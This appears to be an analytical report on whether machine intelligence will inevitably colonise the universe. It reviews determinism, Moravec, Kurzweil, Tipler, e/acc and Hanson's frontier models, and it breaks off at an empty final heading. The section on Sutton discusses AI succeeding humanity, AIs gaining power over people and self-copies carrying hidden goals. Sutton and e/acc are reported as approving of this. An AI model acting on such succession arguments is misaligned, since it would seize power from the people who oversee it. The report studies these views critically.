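# Is It Inevitable That Machine Intelligence Will Colonise the Universe?

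## What the claim says and what "inevitable" can mean

Machine colonisation of the universe is the idea that artificial systems, rather than human crews, will travel from Earth to other stars, settle there and spread further. The strong form of the claim is that people will build machines that can look after themselves, some of those machines will leave the solar system, and over a very long time they will fill the galaxy and move on to others, whatever anyone now decides. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his early work on neural networks, is one of its most direct advocates. Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s* reports a 2016 talk in which he predicted trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt in 2050 and a colonised galaxy a few million years later (the headline merged the two dates). In TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, he says that AIs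 travelling by radio at the speed of light will cover the galaxy "within a few hundred thousand years". The timescales differ, but he attaches no conditions to either prediction.

In this report, *machine intelligence* means an artificial system that can plan, build and maintain itself without human help. It need not be conscious. Current AI systems fall well short of this, because people still make their chips and run their power stations.

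A *self-replicating probe* is a spacecraft, or a set of machines, that builds copies of itself from material at its destination and sends them on. The Debrief traces self-replicating machines to the mathematician John von Neumann. The central part of such a machine is a "universal constructor". Ellery's *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value* describes this as a general-purpose automated factory, with supporting robotic devices, that can manufacture a copy of itself if programmed appropriately. A small launch could matter so much because the probes multiply. If each probe makes two more and every copy does the same, the fortieth generation alone would number about a trillion, more than most estimates of the stars in the Milky Way.

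*Expansion*, or colonisation, is the lasting spread of machine intelligence to other star systems, where it uses local matter and energy. The two Voyager spacecraft are in interstellar space but do not count, because they will do nothing at any star they reach. Sending machine intelligence by radio also counts as expansion, but it needs a receiver at the far end, so some hardware has to make the slow trip first.

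### Five senses of "inevitable"

People who call this outcome inevitable can mean quite different things, and evidence for one meaning often does nothing for another.

In the strictest sense, an outcome is inevitable if physical law requires it. The Sun's brightening meets this standard. The Debrief notes that it will extinguish all life on the Earth's surface in about a billion years, though that also depends on nobody shading or moving the Earth. Machine expansion doesn't meet the standard, because physical law allows interstellar probes but doesn't require anyone to build them. The dying Sun gives somebody a motive to build self-replicating machines, but a motive doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

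Other outcomes are certain only if technological development continues. Once rockets could reach the Moon, somebody was going to photograph its far side, and the Soviet probe Luna 3 did so in 1959. If every government had given up rocketry in 1950, nobody would have taken the photograph. In his technological completion conjecture, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that a civilisation will obtain every important basic capability technology could give, provided its development does not effectively cease. A person can accept a conditional claim like this and still think development will quite likely stop.

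An outcome can also be inevitable in the sense that almost any starting point would have led to it. Historians use the word *contingency* for the degree to which an outcome would have differed had earlier events or choices differed, and these outcomes have low contingency. Railways show both low and high contingency. The United States, Britain and France all built them despite having quite different political institutions, so some sort of railway looks hard to avoid for an industrial country of the nineteenth century. The arrangements around the railway were more contingent. According to *technological inevitability* (2008), several solutions would have handled the transport and marketing of grain roughly as well as the grain elevator and the futures market that emerged in Chicago.

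The physicist Frank Tipler made a claim of this kind. According to *Self replicating probes in SETI*, he argued that any technologically capable species will develop self-replication because it is the most economical way to explore the galaxy. That claim covers every possible biology and history, but Earth is the only case anyone has observed, and one case is poor evidence for a claim about all of them. Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* makes the point with the car, whose dominance seems inevitable only in hindsight. Even the three railway countries are not independent trials, since they copied from one another.

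"Inevitable" can also loosely mean "very probable". Ten tosses of a fair coin produce at least one head with a probability of 1,023 in 1,024. But a head is not guaranteed, and if a few thousand people try it, some will probably get ten tails. A forecaster who puts the probability of expansion at 99.9% is making an extremely strong claim but still allows that it may never happen.

Finally, people may be able to delay an outcome but not prevent it, as medicine delays death. If machines would take three million years to spread, a ban on probes that held for ten thousand years, longer than any government has lasted, would add only about a third of one per cent to that time. Anything that prevented expansion would therefore have to be close to permanent. The claim that nobody can prevent it is also hard to establish, because it covers every possible attempt, including those nobody has thought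 of yet.

All five senses leave open when expansion becomes inevitable. Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, argued that large technical systems gather "technological momentum". According to The Frailest Thing's *Does Technology Drive History?*, he thought that social forces best explain how young systems behave, while mature ones seem to be driven more by technology. A small number of people can also cause *lock-in*, a state of affairs that persists for an extremely long time once reached. *AI and the resurrection of Technological Determinism* (Héder, 2021) defines technological lock-in as the ability of a limited set of actors to force later generations onto a certain technological trajectory. Expansion could therefore be avoidable today but become inevitable once somebody launches a probe that works.

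### Technological determinism

Much talk of inevitability rests on *technological determinism*, the view that technology follows its own path, or one set by outside pressures, and carries society with it. The political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three readings of this view in an essay in *Does Technology Drive History?* (MIT Press, 1994), and Martin summarises them in a review of the book.

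On the normative reading, norms of technological practice such as efficiency and productivity have become detached from political and ethical values. Applied to space, this would mean that engineers and investors send out probes because they see unused asteroids and starlight as waste, and that people no longer take seriously the question of whether they should. These norms could be very strong, but people have abandoned norms before, so this reading supports at most a tendency towards colonisation.

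The nomological reading (from the Greek for "law") is that technology causes social practice in a law-like way, so that certain machines lead to a certain kind of society. Applied to space, it would mean that once self-replicating factories exist, expansion follows, whoever owns them and whatever the owners believe. The Frailest Thing takes the economist Robert Heilbroner's 1967 essay "Do Machines Make History?" as representative of this view, but Heilbroner was more careful. Martin reports that he confined the argument to capitalism, where he thought the market worked autonomously and pushed technology in one direction, and that he later retreated to a "soft determinism" in which technology and society act on each other.

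On the unintended-consequences reading, nobody can foresee the effects of technology. A mining company might release self-copying machines among the asteroids and lose control of them. This is a relatively plausible way for machines to reach the stars, but it is a poor reason to call the outcome "inevitable". If inventions regularly surprise their inventors, a confident prediction about the next few million years is harder to defend.

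Bimber concluded that only the nomological reading is both technological and deterministic, and then only if "technology" means artefacts. If the word also covers production processes, society becomes one of the causes again. He also thought that a theory of history strict enough to qualify would be implausible. Most specialists agree with him. Martin finds it hard to name any historian of technology who holds the nomological view, and according to the publisher's summary at the MIT STS Program (1994), historians generally regard technologies as social products, open to democratic control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) applies the objection to forecasts about AI. It argues that strong determinism fails across much of human history and that the future probably contains more forks than the usual scenarios allow, but it credits determinists with keeping hard limits such as energy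 in view.

This is good evidence against the idea that the mere existence of a machine settles what people do with it. It is weaker evidence against the expansion claim than one might expect, for two reasons. The first is scale. The historian Thomas Misa observed that determinist accounts are common at the level of broad trends but fail when someone looks closely at a firm or a town. Filling a galaxy is a very broad trend, so an advocate of expansion does not need to know which company launches the probe, or in which century.

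The other reason is that Bimber's test separates artefacts from the people who make decisions. Schmidhuber expects an AI civilisation that sets its own goals. That would be an artefact that makes decisions, and historians have no past cases of that to study. Their scepticism applies fully to the early period, when people choose what to build, but it is unclear how far it applies after that.

Belief in determinism can also affect events when determinism is false. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that influential people act on the belief, with real consequences. For example, investors who think expansion is coming anyway may well fund it.

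### Physical determinism and fate

If causal determinism is true, everything that happens had to happen, so some readers will suspect that physics settles the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines determinism roughly as the view that, given the way things are at one time, natural law fixes what happens afterwards. Philosophers and physicists disagree about whether it is true.

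If determinism is true, the past has already settled everything, including whether machines will fill the galaxy, and the answer may be that they won't. Determinism also gives technology no special role, because the entire state of the world fixes the future, and machines are a small part of it. Tools might drive society in a deterministic world, or priests might decide which tools anyone may make. Conversely, technology could push every society along much the same path even if physics involved real chance, just as a casino makes money from honest dice.

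*Fatalism* is the view that an outcome will occur whatever anyone does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes it from determinism by what guarantees the outcome. For the fatalist, the guarantee comes from the will of the gods, their foreknowledge or some purpose in the universe; for the determinist, it comes from causes and laws, and human decisions are among the causes. If a treaty in the year 2300 grounded every probe, a determinist would say that earlier events made the treaty certain, but also that the treaty stopped the probes, which would otherwise have flown. A fatalist about expansion has to say that the probes will fly with or without such a treaty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the corresponding point about individuals, that someone could do what she wants to do even if prior causes determine that she does it.

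The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows a looser sense in which determinism makes every event that will happen "destined", given the past. That is as true of the treaty as of the launch, so it gives diplomats no reason to stop negotiating. Schmidhuber sometimes sounds closer to fatalism than to determinism, as when he tells TelecomTV that "the universe wants to make its next step towards high complexity". He may mean this figuratively. If he means it literally, he is making a claim about cosmic purpose, which evidence about rockets or computers would not establish.

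A person could be certain that the future is fixed and still have no idea what will happen. Even if strict laws govern a chaotic system throughout, small differences in it grow until no reasonable finite observer can say what it will do.

### The claim as a chain of six links

Six conditions must hold for expansion to happen. The last column of the table gives the chance that all the conditions up to that row hold, if each has a 90% chance of holding once the earlier ones do.

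| Link | What it requires | Chance so far |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Civilisation lasts long enough to do the building | 90% |
| Construction | Someone builds capable machine intelligence | 81% |
| Replication | Machines can cross to another star and copy themselves there | 73% |
| Motive | Some agent, human or machine, wants expansion | 66% |
| No veto | No one stops it | 59% |
| Persistence | The spread continues beyond the first few systems | 53% |

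The final figure is 0.9 to the sixth power, or 0.531. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. Six steps that are each 90% likely are together only slightly more likely than not. If each step is 80% likely, the result is 26%, and at 99% it is 94%. For the whole chain to be 99% likely, the steps must average about 99.8%.

The arithmetic is valid only if each figure is conditional on the links before it. For instance, the 90% for replication has to be the chance that it works given that civilisation has survived and built capable machine intelligence, which would presumably be good at engineering. Stand-alone figures don't determine the total. If six links each have a 90% chance taken separately, the total could be anywhere from 40%, if no two ever fail together, to 90%, if all six always fail together.

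An advocate of inevitability can fairly object to the flat 90%. "Some agent wants it" takes only one agent, out of perhaps billions, at any time over millions of years, so it may be close to certain. So many agents would also make a lasting veto harder to maintain. But the last two links involve a great deal that is unknown. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, earlier events are enough to produce a later one only with an open-ended proviso that nothing interferes. For example, a televised football match leads Ted to go to the fridge for a beer, unless an asteroid is about to hit his house. Machines, a method and a motive would likewise be enough for expansion only if nothing interfered.

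The senses of "inevitable" bear on different parts of the chain. The claim that expansion is certain if development continues assumes survival, which raises the illustrative total to 59% but leaves the other five links to be argued for. The claim that nobody can prevent expansion mainly concerns the veto. Expansion would be inevitable as a law of physics only if all six links were at exactly 100%.

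Writers on the subject hold four main positions. The first is that machine expansion is the next stage of cosmic history, after chemistry, life and human beings. The second is that competition among states, firms and eventually machines will force expansion even if almost no one would have chosen it. The third, more cautious, is that expansion is one of several possible futures, and that accidents and decisions could still bring it about or rule it out. The fourth is that advanced civilisations tend to stay at home, and that this is why we see no sign of them.

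## The view that machine expansion is the next stage of cosmic history

Several scientists and engineers see machine intelligence as the latest step in a sequence that began with the Big Bang. In their account, matter formed stars and planets, life arose on at least one planet and developed brains, and people are now building machines that will carry intelligence to the rest of the universe. Schmidhuber's remark about the universe wanting its next step is an example of this view. Other writers give the fullest versions of it, and they reach similar conclusions by quite different arguments.

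### Moravec's mind children and Kurzweil's sixth epoch

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the best-known picture of this view in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He thought that human culture had long been moving out of our genes and into memories, libraries and computers, and that it still needed people only because machines couldn't yet maintain and reproduce themselves. Once they could, he thought, culture would pass from one generation of machines to the next without us. He called the result a "postbiological" world, in which our "artificial progeny" have taken over (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s* *Mind Children*).

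In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) predicted that taxes would help drive machine industry off Earth. He expected robots to reach human-level reasoning in the 2030s and then take over all of industry. Humans would keep the vote and use it to tax the robot companies, both to fund lifelong pensions for themselves and to discourage large, dangerous facilities on Earth. The companies would still need huge research projects to beat their competitors, so they would send small "seed" colonies to asteroids, where they would grow into factories using local material. Some colonies would outlive their parent firms. Free of taxes and human law, they would redesign themselves as they liked, alongside former humans who had given up the right to live on Earth in return for unlimited enhancement. Moravec calls both groups "Exes", and he thinks some of them may go on to the nearby stars.

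Each step in this story is an ordinary commercial or political decision. That makes the story more plausible than most accounts of cosmic destiny, but it also makes it easy to see how things could go differently. If voters taxed factories in space as heavily as those on Earth, firms would have less reason to leave. Moravec expected general-purpose robots to spread through factories and into some homes between 2000 and 2010. His timetable has slipped, but a delay of a few decades matters little to a claim about millions of years.

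Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, divides history into six epochs. The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, lists them as physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and "The Universe Wakes Up". Each epoch uses the methods of the one before to store information in a new way. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises matter and energy so that they compute. The speed of light may make this slow, but Kurzweil expects it "in any event" and calls it the "ultimate destiny" of the universe. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, he argues that intelligence will eventually "trump cosmology". He told Big Think that the sixth epoch is "when we go out into the rest of the universe". By "we" he means people who have merged with their machines, whereas in 1988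 Moravec expected machines to replace people.

Kurzweil's main evidence is that change has accelerated. He plots milestones in biology and technology on logarithmic scales, and the gaps between them shrink along a roughly straight line, from two billion years between the origin of life and cells to fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. To show that he didn't just pick convenient events, he combines fifteen lists from different compilers. But all the compilers were modern, and people remember recent events in more detail, so the lists would show some crowding near the present even if change had not accelerated.

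Even if the acceleration is real, it is weak evidence for the sixth epoch. Every milestone since life began happened on one planet, so the pattern includes no settlement of another star system. Kurzweil illustrates exponential growth with lily pads that double every few days until they cover a lake, but this example also shows that such growth can stop at a physical limit. The argument also infers the next stage of history from the pattern of earlier stages, which the philosopher Karl Popper rejected as historical prophecy.

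### Sutton's argument for succession

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards), also divides cosmic history into four stages: dust, stars, life and designed entities. Living things replicate, meaning they can make copies of themselves without understanding how the copies work, as people do when they have children. Designed entities are understood by their makers, who can therefore change them quickly and deliberately.

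Sutton supports this picture with an argument that doesn't depend on it. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview, Patel asked him why he thinks AI will succeed humanity. Sutton gave a four-step argument that succession, either to AI or to humans augmented with it, is inevitable.

He starts from the claim that no government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant point of view. This is clearly true today, but the argument depends on it staying true for as long as the other steps take. Even then, the claim is too weak, because governments can agree on a particular restriction while disagreeing about almost everything else. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, for example, they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A similar agreement on AI would be much harder, because those chemicals had affordable substitutes and superintelligence may not.

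The next step in the argument is that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. Brains produce intelligence from ordinary matter, so there is a mechanism to find, and "eventually" allows plenty of time. The step still depends on research continuing. Machines could also succeed humans without it if engineers keep training capable systems whose inner workings they understand poorly, as they already do, but those successors would not be "designed" in Sutton's sense.

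The third step is that development won't stop at human level. There is no known reason why the human brain, which has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, should be the upper limit. Patel points out that the Go program AlphaGo was already superhuman and that its successor AlphaZero could beat it every time. Go is a narrow task, but the example shows that progress need not stop once machines match people. Stopping there on purpose would require everyone able to continue to decide not to, so this step depends on the first.

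Finally, Sutton says that the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time. This looks right when comparing species, since chimpanzees are stronger than people but depend on human decisions for their survival. It looks much less right among people. The physicists who built the atomic bomb did not get to decide how to use it. Sutton could reply that a superintelligence would exceed us by far more than one person exceeds another. Moravec nonetheless describes a world in which far more intelligent companies remain under human control, because people wrote the companies' motives and the companies enjoy serving. Such control would have to keep working indefinitely, and a single failure might be enough to end it. That helps Sutton's argument, but it makes his last step likely at best, and he calls all four steps "clear and sure to happen".

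Even if all four steps are correct, the conclusion is about who holds power on Earth, and none of the steps concerns space. To get from succession to expansion, Sutton would still need the last four links of the chain: replication, motive, no veto and persistence. Either succession or expansion could happen without the other. In Moravec's story, machines reach the stars while humans keep the Earth. In Sutton's, machines could take over the Earth and stay on it.

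The last step of Sutton's argument could also make the first one false. If power keeps going to the most intelligent agent, a single agent may end up holding all of it, and the world would then have the unified point of view that Sutton says it lacks. Bostrom calls such an arrangement a *singleton*, a single decision-making order at the highest level that can prevent challenges to itself. A singleton could decide whether to send out probes to colonise the universe or to forbid them.

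Sutton expects AIs to send out copies of themselves to learn things and report back, but he warns that the returning information could carry viruses or hidden goals that take over the original. His examples are on Earth, but a copy that had spent ten thousand years at another star would presumably be harder to trust, so a cautious AI might prefer not to make one.

### Tipler's Omega Point

Tipler, who claimed that every technological species will develop self-replication, looked to physics for the missing guarantee. In *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), he and the cosmologist John Barrow proposed the *Final Anthropic Principle*, which holds that intelligent information-processing must arise in the universe and, once it does, will never die out. This implies expansion, because nothing confined to one planet can last forever. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, Tipler (2007) expects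 the Sun to engulf the Earth within six billion years. He also holds that nothing can stop a species from spreading between the stars once it has left its planet, and he uses the same premise to argue that there are no aliens nearby.

For life never to die out, the universe has to end in a suitable way. In the ending Tipler proposed, which he called the *Omega Point*, the universe stops expanding and collapses to a single point. Life, which by then controls the whole universe, carries out an infinite number of calculations before the end. An infinite number can fit into a finite time. If the first calculation takes a second and each one after it takes half as long as the last, all of them finish within two seconds. Tipler thinks only AIs could do this, because humans could not exist in so small a universe.

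Recollapse matters for two reasons, the first of which is that it supplies energy. On Tipler's account, the total energy of a closed universe (one that is finite and curves back on itself) is exactly zero, because the positive energy of matter and radiation balances the negative energy of gravity. Gravitational energy is inversely proportional to the universe's size, so each time the universe halves in size, the negative energy doubles and the positive energy doubles to match. As the size approaches zero, the energy available to life grows without limit.

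The second is communication, because a civilisation that fills the universe can act as one only if signals can cross it. The angle through which light travels around a closed universe of radius *R* is the integral of d*t*/*R*, where *t* is time and the speed of light is 1. In a closed universe full of ordinary matter, light gets around exactly once between the Big Bang and the final collapse, so distant regions lose contact before the end. Tipler, Graber and colleagues, in *Closed Universes With Black Holes But No Event Horizons*, describe a universe in which *R* shrinks in proportion to *T* − *t*, the time left before the final collapse at time *T*. The integral is then infinite, so light circles the universe infinitely many times and no region loses contact with another.

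In 1998 astronomers announced that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. If this continues, the universe will never collapse, and most of it will move permanently out of reach. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) treats the discovery as a problem for the Omega Point. Tipler did not give up the theory. In a reply quoted in Finney's *Tipler & Omega in an accelerating cosmos* (2000), he says the known laws of physics "leave me no choice".

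His reasoning starts from Stephen Hawking's demonstration that black holes slowly evaporate. One that evaporated completely would seem to destroy all information about what had fallen in. That would violate *unitarity*, the rule in quantum mechanics that the complete state of the universe at one time fixes its state at every other time, past and future. Tipler concludes that the universe must end before any black hole finishes evaporating, which for one with the mass of the Sun would take about 10^64 years. Something must therefore stop the acceleration, and he thinks life will do it. In *Feynman-Weinberg Quantum Gravity and the Extended Standard Model* (2007), he proposes that our descendants will annihilate protons for energy. He attributes the acceleration to the excess of matter over antimatter, so using up the matter would end it. He told Horgan in *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*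 (2024) that he should have predicted the acceleration. He had expected it during the contraction instead, which he calls "the worst mistake of my life".

The argument assumes that black holes would violate unitarity if they evaporated completely, which is disputed. Tipler and colleagues mention other ways to solve this problem. Jacob Bekenstein showed that information might leak out in the radiation, though he did not show that all of it does. If all of it escapes, black holes can evaporate completely without violating unitarity, and the universe does not have to end. The argument also implies that the laws of physics would contradict each other unless some civilisation's descendants dismantle enough protons. It is more likely that one of the premises is wrong than that these descendants are certain to do so.

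Recollapse has recently become a live possibility again. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps distant galaxies, has found hints that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, changes over time. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, find compelling evidence that it is decaying. In one of their models the data favour, at 93.8%, a future that may end in collapse. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025) fits a different model and puts the end about 20 billion years away. It cites a significance of 4.2 sigma for changing dark energy, short of the five that physicists usually require for a discovery. *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) explains that dark energy could also regain its strength or fade towards zero, and that the universe would not collapse in either case.

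Evidence that the universe will collapse would give Tipler's argument only limited support. The universe would still have to shrink in the special way that keeps every region in contact. If dark energy reversed by itself, nobody would need to burn protons to stop the acceleration, so Tipler would lose one of his reasons for thinking that physics requires life.

The Omega Point theory's problems do little to weaken the more modest claim that machines will fill the galaxy. Tipler thinks our descendants could use up a region reaching as far as 10 billion light years even if the universe's expansion accelerates forever. But without the Omega Point, there is no guarantee that machines will spread this way.

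### The thermodynamic argument

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement to advance technology, including AI, as fast as possible. One of its founders writes as Beff Jezos, whom Bankless identifies as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who runs the AI start-up Extropic. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) try to derive expansion from thermodynamics.

Jezos and bayeslord begin with *dissipative adaptation*, the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter driven by an outside source of energy can arrange itself to absorb and use that energy. They take it to mean that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy, or waste heat. In their view, life does this, intelligence helps life do it faster, and markets and companies do it on a larger scale. Most free energy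 lies beyond the solar system, so they argue that intelligence will have to go there and leave biology behind to do so. They call this tendency the "will of the universe".

England's actual result is narrower. It extends a 1999 formula by Gavin Crooks, under which a process is e^S times as likely as its exact reverse, where S is the entropy it produces (in suitable units). For example, billiard balls slow down through friction but practically never speed up again by drawing heat from the table. England used the formula to compare two possible outcomes from the same starting point. Which outcome is more likely depends on how close each is to thermal equilibrium, how easily each process could reverse, how much work the system dissipates, and how much that dissipation varies between routes. Greater dissipation makes an outcome more likely only if the other three factors are equal.

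*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts England's derivation but argues that it can't support the conclusion. A tree turns sunlight into heat, but so does bare soil, at about the same rate. Mercury receives roughly as much sunlight in total as the Earth and has no life. The formula also assumes an outside source of energy, and the universe as a whole has none that we know of. If the aim were to produce entropy, the best method would be to throw everything into a black hole, which would produce far more than life could from the same matter.

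So a tendency to dissipate energy doesn't select any particular technology. For example, starlight warms an asteroid whether or not there is a probe factory on it.

An accelerationist can answer the example of the tree. Most starlight hits nothing and crosses empty space for billions of years. Machines around a star could absorb that light at about 6,000 kelvin and release it as heat at about 300, which would increase dissipation by producing roughly twenty times as much entropy. But that doesn't make such machines inevitable, because physical systems often fail to reach states that thermodynamics favours. Graphite is more stable than diamond at ordinary pressures, yet diamonds last for billions of years because they turn into graphite so slowly.

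The best reply drops the thermodynamic argument and relies on a different claim from the same notes, that more intelligent systems are better at finding resources and will therefore become more common. Suppose a thousand machine societies start with one star system each. If 999 of them never expand and the other doubles its number of star systems every 10,000 years, after 100,000 years it will have more than all the rest combined.

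This is a much better argument, but it depends on selection, not entropy. It requires at least one society to begin spreading and its neighbours to let it. Selection also favours whatever spreads best, which may not be the most intelligent or the most conscious. Jezos and bayeslord assert that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out, but don't explain why consciousness would help a machine to copy itself.

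### Forecast and approval

Expecting machines to fill the galaxy is different from welcoming it, but most of the writers above do both. In *The technology of universal intelligence* (What Is Enlightenment?, 2003), Kurzweil says one could call filling our part of the universe with intelligence "an end in itself". Moravec describes the machines as a possible "worthy successor" to humanity. He leaves some room for choice, however, and ends *Mind Children* by arguing that people can set goals for themselves and steer evolution a little.

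Tipler is more ambivalent about the descendants he predicts. He compares them to locusts and admits that they may not be good by our standards. He isn't worried that AIs might exterminate humanity, because he expects them to resurrect us later.

Sutton forecasts that machines will succeed humans on Earth and thinks we should be proud of it. He accepts that this could go badly, and says we can choose whether to see the machines as our offspring or be horrified by them. Patel shows that one can accept the forecast without approving of it. He accepts all four steps of the argument, but is not reassured by the idea that the machines would be our offspring. He points out that the Nazis were human too, and nobody would be happy to hand them the future just because they are our kin.

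Jezos and bayeslord go further and treat the forecast as a reason for approval. They want people to follow the "will of the universe" because it is the universe's will. The LessWrong essay objects that nature also gave us high infant mortality, and people were right to fight it. It adds that if we can choose whether to go along with the tendency, the tendency can't be very strong, unlike gravity, which someone falling out of an aeroplane can't choose to disobey.

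The same tension appears in Mindplex's *Should we still want biological space colonists?* (2025), which calls the colonisation of space both our destiny and our duty. It predicts that conscious robots will do most of the colonising and says that the universe belongs to them. But it also concedes that predictions can fail, and argues that people should start building crewed outposts on the Moon and Mars now in case the robots take longer than expected.

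## The view that competition makes expansion unavoidable

Other writers expect competition alone to make machines spread through space, without assuming that the universe tends towards any particular end. They argue that if states, firms or machines expand at different speeds, the fastest will end up with most of the resources, whether or not anyone likes the result. Jezos and bayeslord relied on this kind of selection, but others have developed the idea in far more detail and with less enthusiasm.

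### How competition can override choice

The process requires actors with different practices, some of which help them win wars or markets. The losers then copy the winners or disappear. Nineteenth-century Japan is a clear case of copying. Its government had restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries when American warships arrived in 1853. Within fifty years, the country had railways, a conscript army and a modern navy. Many of the leaders who introduced these had started their careers wanting to expel the foreigners, but they changed course because Japan could not do so without modern guns.

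The theory of *military-economic adaptationism* generalises this argument, holding that military and economic competition keep technology, and the societies that use it, on a narrow range of paths. On this theory, rivals rather than the machine itself force a machine's owners to act. The theory would therefore fail Bimber's test for technological determinism, since rivalry between societies is one of the causes. An advocate of inevitable expansion can still use it, because it gives a reason why most people's preferences might not matter.

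The theory also helps to explain Misa's observation that determinist accounts work better for broad trends than for a single firm or town. Suppose some practice lets a country's economy grow 1% a year faster than its neighbours' economies. After ten years, bad luck or bad government could easily hide its relative gain of about 10%. But its size relative to theirs will have grown 2.7-fold after a century and about 145-fold after five centuries. A historian of one factory will therefore find real choices, while someone comparing continents over five hundred years may find very few. Filling a galaxy would take far longer than that, so the theory should apply well to it, provided that the competition lasts as long as the expansion.

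Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an *evolutionary future* as one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The world must end up persistently and significantly different from anything the dominant actors would have picked beforehand, though such a future could still be good. A compromise that leaves all sides a little unhappy doesn't qualify, because it still counts as chosen. The same is true of competition that somebody set up for a purpose, such as an election.

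Assadi's historical example is the replacement of foraging by farming. Farmers got more food from the same area of land than hunter-gatherers did, so they could support larger populations. When the two groups fought over land, the farmers tended to win. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves, and after thousands of years nearly everyone lived by agriculture. Yet early farmers were worse nourished than foragers and had more disease. Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because Stone Age people had no way to make a collective decision across a continent.

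The spread of farming is a good example of people losing a way of life that most of them would probably have kept, but competition only partly explains it. Competition with farmers explains why foragers gave way once they had farming neighbours. It can't explain why the first farmers started planting, since they had no such neighbours. Other causes must explain that, and they seem to have been fairly common, because people took up farming independently in several parts of the world. The argument has the same gap when applied to space, because competition with expanding neighbours can't explain why the first expansion would begin.

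One objection is that the modern world doesn't look like this. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and more of it would probably make them more competitive. Constitutions and religions keep features that a few people chose centuries ago. Assadi accepts these cases but gives two reasons why they may not last. First, wealth per person can't grow forever on a fixed stock of resources, and if population eventually catches up, people living near subsistence will have little to spare for anything except survival. Second, technology now changes too quickly for competition to eliminate less effective institutions. Institutions that suit one generation of technology are still spreading when the next arrives, but if progress ever slows, selection will have time to remove the less effective ones. Birth rates in most rich countries are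 currently too low to bring population back up against its limits. But groups that keep having large families will make up a growing share of the population if their children do the same, and digital minds could copy themselves much faster than people have children.

### Hanson's colonisation frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson turned the argument into a mathematical model of interstellar colonisation. Colonists travel as "seeds" between "oases", places with concentrated resources, such as stars. A seed lands, grows a colony and launches more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so the first to arrive keeps each one. Hanson assumes that technology has stopped improving and that everyone has the same designs. He also assumes that colonists want different things and are free to pursue them, and that the process has run long enough for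 selection to determine who is at the front of the expansion.

The main quantity in the model is the number of seeds from one colony that survive to reach the next region:

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

Here *R* is the resources the colony has available when it launches, *C* is the resources needed for each extra seed, and *A* is the number of seeds that must be sent for one to survive the trip. If a colony has enough resources for a million seeds and one in a million survives the trip, then *G* = 1 and the colony just replaces itself.

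Colonists at the leading edge are those who spread at the highest average speed without dying out, which requires *G* to be at least 1. At the stable edge, *G* is exactly 1, so on average only one of the seeds a colony launches founds another colony, however many it launches. Suppose instead that two seeds from each colony survived on average. Some colonists could then launch a little sooner or fly a little farther, lose more seeds, and still keep up their numbers. They would pull ahead and become the new leading edge. This would continue until there was no spare growth left to trade for speed.

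The same reasoning shows how highly colonists would value tougher seeds. If the danger per light-year is constant, the number of seeds needed for one survivor rises exponentially with distance, so halving the danger reduces that number to its square root. Hanson concludes that a trillion ordinary seeds are worth as much as a million that are twice as penetrating, or a thousand that are four times as penetrating.

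In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson describes the lives this competition would produce in a million years. Frontier colonists devote almost no resources to luxuries, because those resources could go into faster growth or travel. They use up an oasis without caring what happens to it after they leave. They accept terrible odds for each seed, since losses average out over a wide frontier, but are warier of dangers that could strike a whole region at once. Those who fall slightly behind become even more willing to take risks, because only a long shot could get them back to the front. Hanson thinks they might still find their lives happy or noble, much as subsistence farmers did.

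These colonists don't need to be cruel or greedy by nature. Colonies that stop expanding to pursue other things, such as the arts, may last for billions of years, but the frontier will be occupied by those that keep expanding.

### Why distance weakens central control

A government at home might try to stop this race. According to Hanson, its chance to do so comes during a "crucial era" that begins when competitive interstellar colonisation first becomes possible. While the home economy is still growing and innovating quickly, the government can punish early defectors by sending richer and better-equipped expeditions after them. It loses that advantage once growth and innovation slow.

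Suppose colonists a thousand light-years away stop obeying orders. The news takes a thousand years to reach home, and by then the colonists have moved on. If both sides use the same mature technology, the ships sent after them are no faster and never catch up. Threats and rewards fail for the same reason. Once enough different kinds of colonist are far enough away and moving fast enough, nobody can call them back.

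The speed of light stops a centre from reacting in time to events at the frontier, but the centre could still exert control by giving all colonists the same goals before they left. Hanson accepts that a civilisation that wanted to spread slowly would do so if every colonist had nearly the same personality and worked to prevent deviation in its neighbours, descendants and future self. He treats this as an extreme case, but it means his prediction depends on colonists not being coordinated in this way before departure, as well as on physics.

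### What the models predict

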